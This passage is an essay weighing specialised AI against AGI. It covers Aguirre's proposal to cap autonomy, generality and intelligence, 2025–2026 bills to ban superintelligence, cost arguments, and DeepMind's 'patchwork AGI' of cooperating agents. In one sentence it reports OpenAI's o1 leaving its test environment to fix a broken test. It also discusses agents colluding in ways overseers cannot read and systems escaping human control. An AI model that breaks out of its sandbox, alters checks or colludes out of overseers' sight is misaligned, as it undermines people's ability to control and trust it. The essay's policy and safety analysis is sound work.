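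Nearly all of Gwern's argument concerns agency, not generality. A trading program that no longer waits for a human still only trades, so the argument gives no reason to expect generalists to beat specialists. The exception is that the useful actions include searching the internet, using other software and collecting new data, and a system that can do all of this can take on tasks its builders never prepared it for.

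Whether AI systems tend to become agents is a separate question. In the comments on the online essay *AGI isn't just a technology*, one person objected that language models had turned out to be intelligent without any drive to change the world. Another replied that in June 2020 someone took only a few weeks to connect one to a computer's command line and try to make it autonomous. Both may be right, since people can turn a system without drives into an agent, and agents are more useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training also makes AI systems behave more like agents as they learn to solve harder problems. It cites OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test. In either case, a company that wants to sell pure tools has to resist pressure from both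 customers and competitors.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes prohibiting AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at mental tasks. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties. He describes AGI as the combination of all three. He thinks people owe their effectiveness to this combination, and that a machine with all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people and escape their control.

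In the table, the examples of single properties and the passive "oracle" are Aguirre's, and the other two pairs are illustrations.

| High in | Example | Aguirre's position |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A program that bids in auctions | Least risky |
| Generality | A small language model | Least risky |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo | Least risky |
| Autonomy and intelligence | An expert self-driving truck | Useful, but needs careful management |
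| Autonomy and generality | A mediocre office assistant that works unsupervised | Useful, but needs careful management |
| Generality and intelligence | An oracle that only answers questions | Useful, but needs careful management |
| All three | AGI | Not to be built until people can guarantee its safety |

The "Engineering the future" chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* compares an AI tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but has no plans of its own, and AGI to a pet tiger.

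Aguirre proposes that governments measure and cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI models. Enforcement would be feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Safe harbours would protect developers of more limited systems from this liability, which gives them a financial reason to specialise.

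Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay cures for some diseases, because human researchers with good tools would work more slowly than millions of artificial ones. But he thinks waiting is much less risky than rushing, since humanity can still build AGI later if it finds a safe way. AlphaFold supports the claim that specialised tools can greatly speed up science. The later protein work supports his position less well, because in Anthropic's experiment a general agent researched the targets and ran the specialised models, which are jobs he would leave to people.

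A larger difficulty is deciding whether a law should judge how specialised an AI agent is by the product or by the model inside it. A contract-review agent may be narrow only because of a page of instructions that its owner can delete. If a law considers only the product, companies can keep building the general models that Aguirre fears and sell them in narrow wrappers, as some people have proposed for models too dangerous to release. A law that covers the model inside may also deprive many specialised agents of their best component. Aguirre's cap on computation is closer to the second approach. He expects it to affect few specialised systems because most use far less computation than the largest general models.

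Competition also pushes developers to add whatever a specialised system lacks. An oracle becomes more useful when it can act, and an expert driver becomes more useful when it can also load the truck. Aguirre therefore relies on law, whereas Drexler relied mostly on companies' interests. Aguirre would also allow composite systems that are general and highly capable as a whole if people kept control of them, meaning that people make the important decisions and any autonomous part comes with a guarantee stating its probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already give such figures for aircraft. For AI, he hopes that mathematicians and proof software can formally prove some properties, such as that a person can always switch the system off.

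### Bills against superintelligence

Some later proposals to limit advanced AI resemble Aguirre's. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders's office published in 2026, quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. A US Senate bill from 2025 comes closest to Aguirre's three properties. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by the bill tracker LegisLetter, it would set up a programme to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most fields, and possibly modify themselves to avoid human control. LegisLetter says that senators have not yet debated it.

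*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills for such a ban in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the US bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill later in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

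*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out a way to disempower humanity. The first part of the definition does not mention autonomy, so it would cover the oracle that Aguirre allows. The definition also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have such abilities, so putting a narrow wrapper around a general model would probably not exempt the model. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports a narrower definition, AI that exceeds people in most domains. The difference matters because today's leading models arguably already match people in a broad range of tasks.

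The bill also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since Sanders and Casar themselves said that today's models can automate such research. The clause would also ban some specialised AI, such as an agent that did only AI research. It would even ban the services that build other services, which are central to Drexler's plan and which he offered as the safe alternative to AGI.

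None of this is likely to become law soon. The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. In November, Casar proposed a shorter bill aimed only at AI that repeatedly builds better AI, hoping it might attract some Republicans. Such a law would restrict a particular ability, so legislators would not need to define generality.

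### The cost of doing without general models

Even a well-drafted law would have to overcome the problem Ngo raised about shared abilities. Suppose a developer can train a general model for a cost G and adapt it to each task for a, while building a specialist from scratch costs s. For n tasks, the general route is cheaper when G + na < ns, or n > G/(s − a). If the general model costs $500 million, each adaptation $1 million and each specialist $6 million, the general route is cheaper beyond 100 tasks. Once somebody has trained the model and released its weights, other developers don't have to pay G, so they will choose to adapt it whenever a is less than s.

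Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a different conclusion in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) because they consider the cost of running a system. They argue that the leading general models are far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the leading models become much cheaper, a custom model may still cost slightly less. They therefore expect countless specialised agents, with software that sends each task to a suitable one.

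Both arguments can hold, because a company may use an expensive general model to develop a cheap specialist. NVIDIA did this when it trained its small model for programming contests on another general model's solutions. But a specialist made this way does not replace the general model. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the market to choose specialised AI on its own. It matters less to Aguirre, who could accept the extra expense for the sake of safety, although it would be highest for rare diseases and other small fields that cannot afford their own specialist.

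### Specialists that add up to AGI

A ban on general agents might also fail because specialised systems could together pose the dangers people associate with AGI. Most AI researchers are trying to solve the next problem in one of many subfields, such as speech recognition or drug discovery, not to build AGI. If every laboratory pursuing AGI closed, the others would carry on, and their systems might eventually cover almost every task between them, even though nobody had intended that result. This argument shows that narrow goals do not guarantee a narrow result, but it does not explain how thousands of separate programs would come to act together.

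Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a "patchwork AGI" could emerge from many agents that hand tasks to one another, though none of them is an AGI. In their example, an agent asked for a financial report gets a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends with code, and then combines the results. None of the agents could produce the report alone. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills, and an agent might also pay people for tasks it cannot do, such as physical work.

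A network of specialised agents could become generally capable gradually, or suddenly if someone added a better coordinator. People might not notice at first. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but the agents in a network may belong to hundreds of companies. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

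Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the network of agents as a market. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit money that it would lose if it did harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading between agents if activity rose suddenly, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Barriers would separate the market from the open internet and from critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues admit that these barriers reduce the market's value, because agents are useful only if they can affect the world. People who approve the agents' actions might also face more requests than they could read.

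*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the hypothesis and identifies a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Limiting every agent to two of Aguirre's three properties would not close this gap, because a network can have all three even if no single agent does. Aguirre wants people to combine tools into broad, capable systems. These would resemble the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues fear, except that a person would be in charge of them, whereas a patchwork AGI would set its own objectives. Such a system could become a patchwork AGI if its owners gradually stopped supervising it, as Gwern's economic argument predicts they would.

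The evidence for a patchwork AGI is thin. The financial report shows only that agents with different tools can do more together than separately, and a single agent that could search, read documents and run code could attempt the whole job. In *Economy of Minds*, a generalist with every tool did not displace the specialists, but the specialists all ran on the same general model, so their collective ability came largely from that model. Single models have also improved greatly since Tomašev and colleagues wrote that none came close to combining all the abilities AGI would need. A network might still be the first to reach AGI, but its members would probably be general models with different instructions, not narrow systems like AlphaFold.

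Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks, because overseers can read and restrict the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a single model. If so, a patchwork of agents might be the safer kind of AGI. But agents can learn to collude without an explicit agreement, as pricing programs have done by watching each other's prices, so reading their messages would not always reveal it.

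### What each side would have to show

Advocates of building specialised AI instead of AGI would have to show that people can build good specialists without first building a dangerous general model. Protein prediction is encouraging, because ESMFold2 learned from protein sequences and easily beats general models at predicting structures. Work that depends on language and common sense is a harder test. A convincing demonstration would be a legal or medical agent that performed about as well as agents built on a leading general model, but whose developers had not used such a model as its base or to write its training examples. Advocates would also need a test of breadth that inspectors could apply to a model after removing its scaffold, because customers could remove any limits that the scaffold imposes.

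People who think the choice between specialised AI and AGI is an illusion would need to find important problems that a general agent can solve but that specialised AI and human experts together cannot, even with the same computing power and plenty of time. Showing that general models are cheaper would not be enough, because a society can decide to pay extra for safety.

The claim that specialists will become AGI anyway needs different evidence. Researchers could compare a network of narrow agents with its best single member, giving that member the same tools and total computation, and then repeat the comparison on kinds of task nobody had prepared the network for. If the network did well only under a general coordinator, Ngo would be right about where the danger lies, and a regulator could focus on the coordinator. If it did well with a simple router, restricting general models would not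 be enough to prevent AGI.
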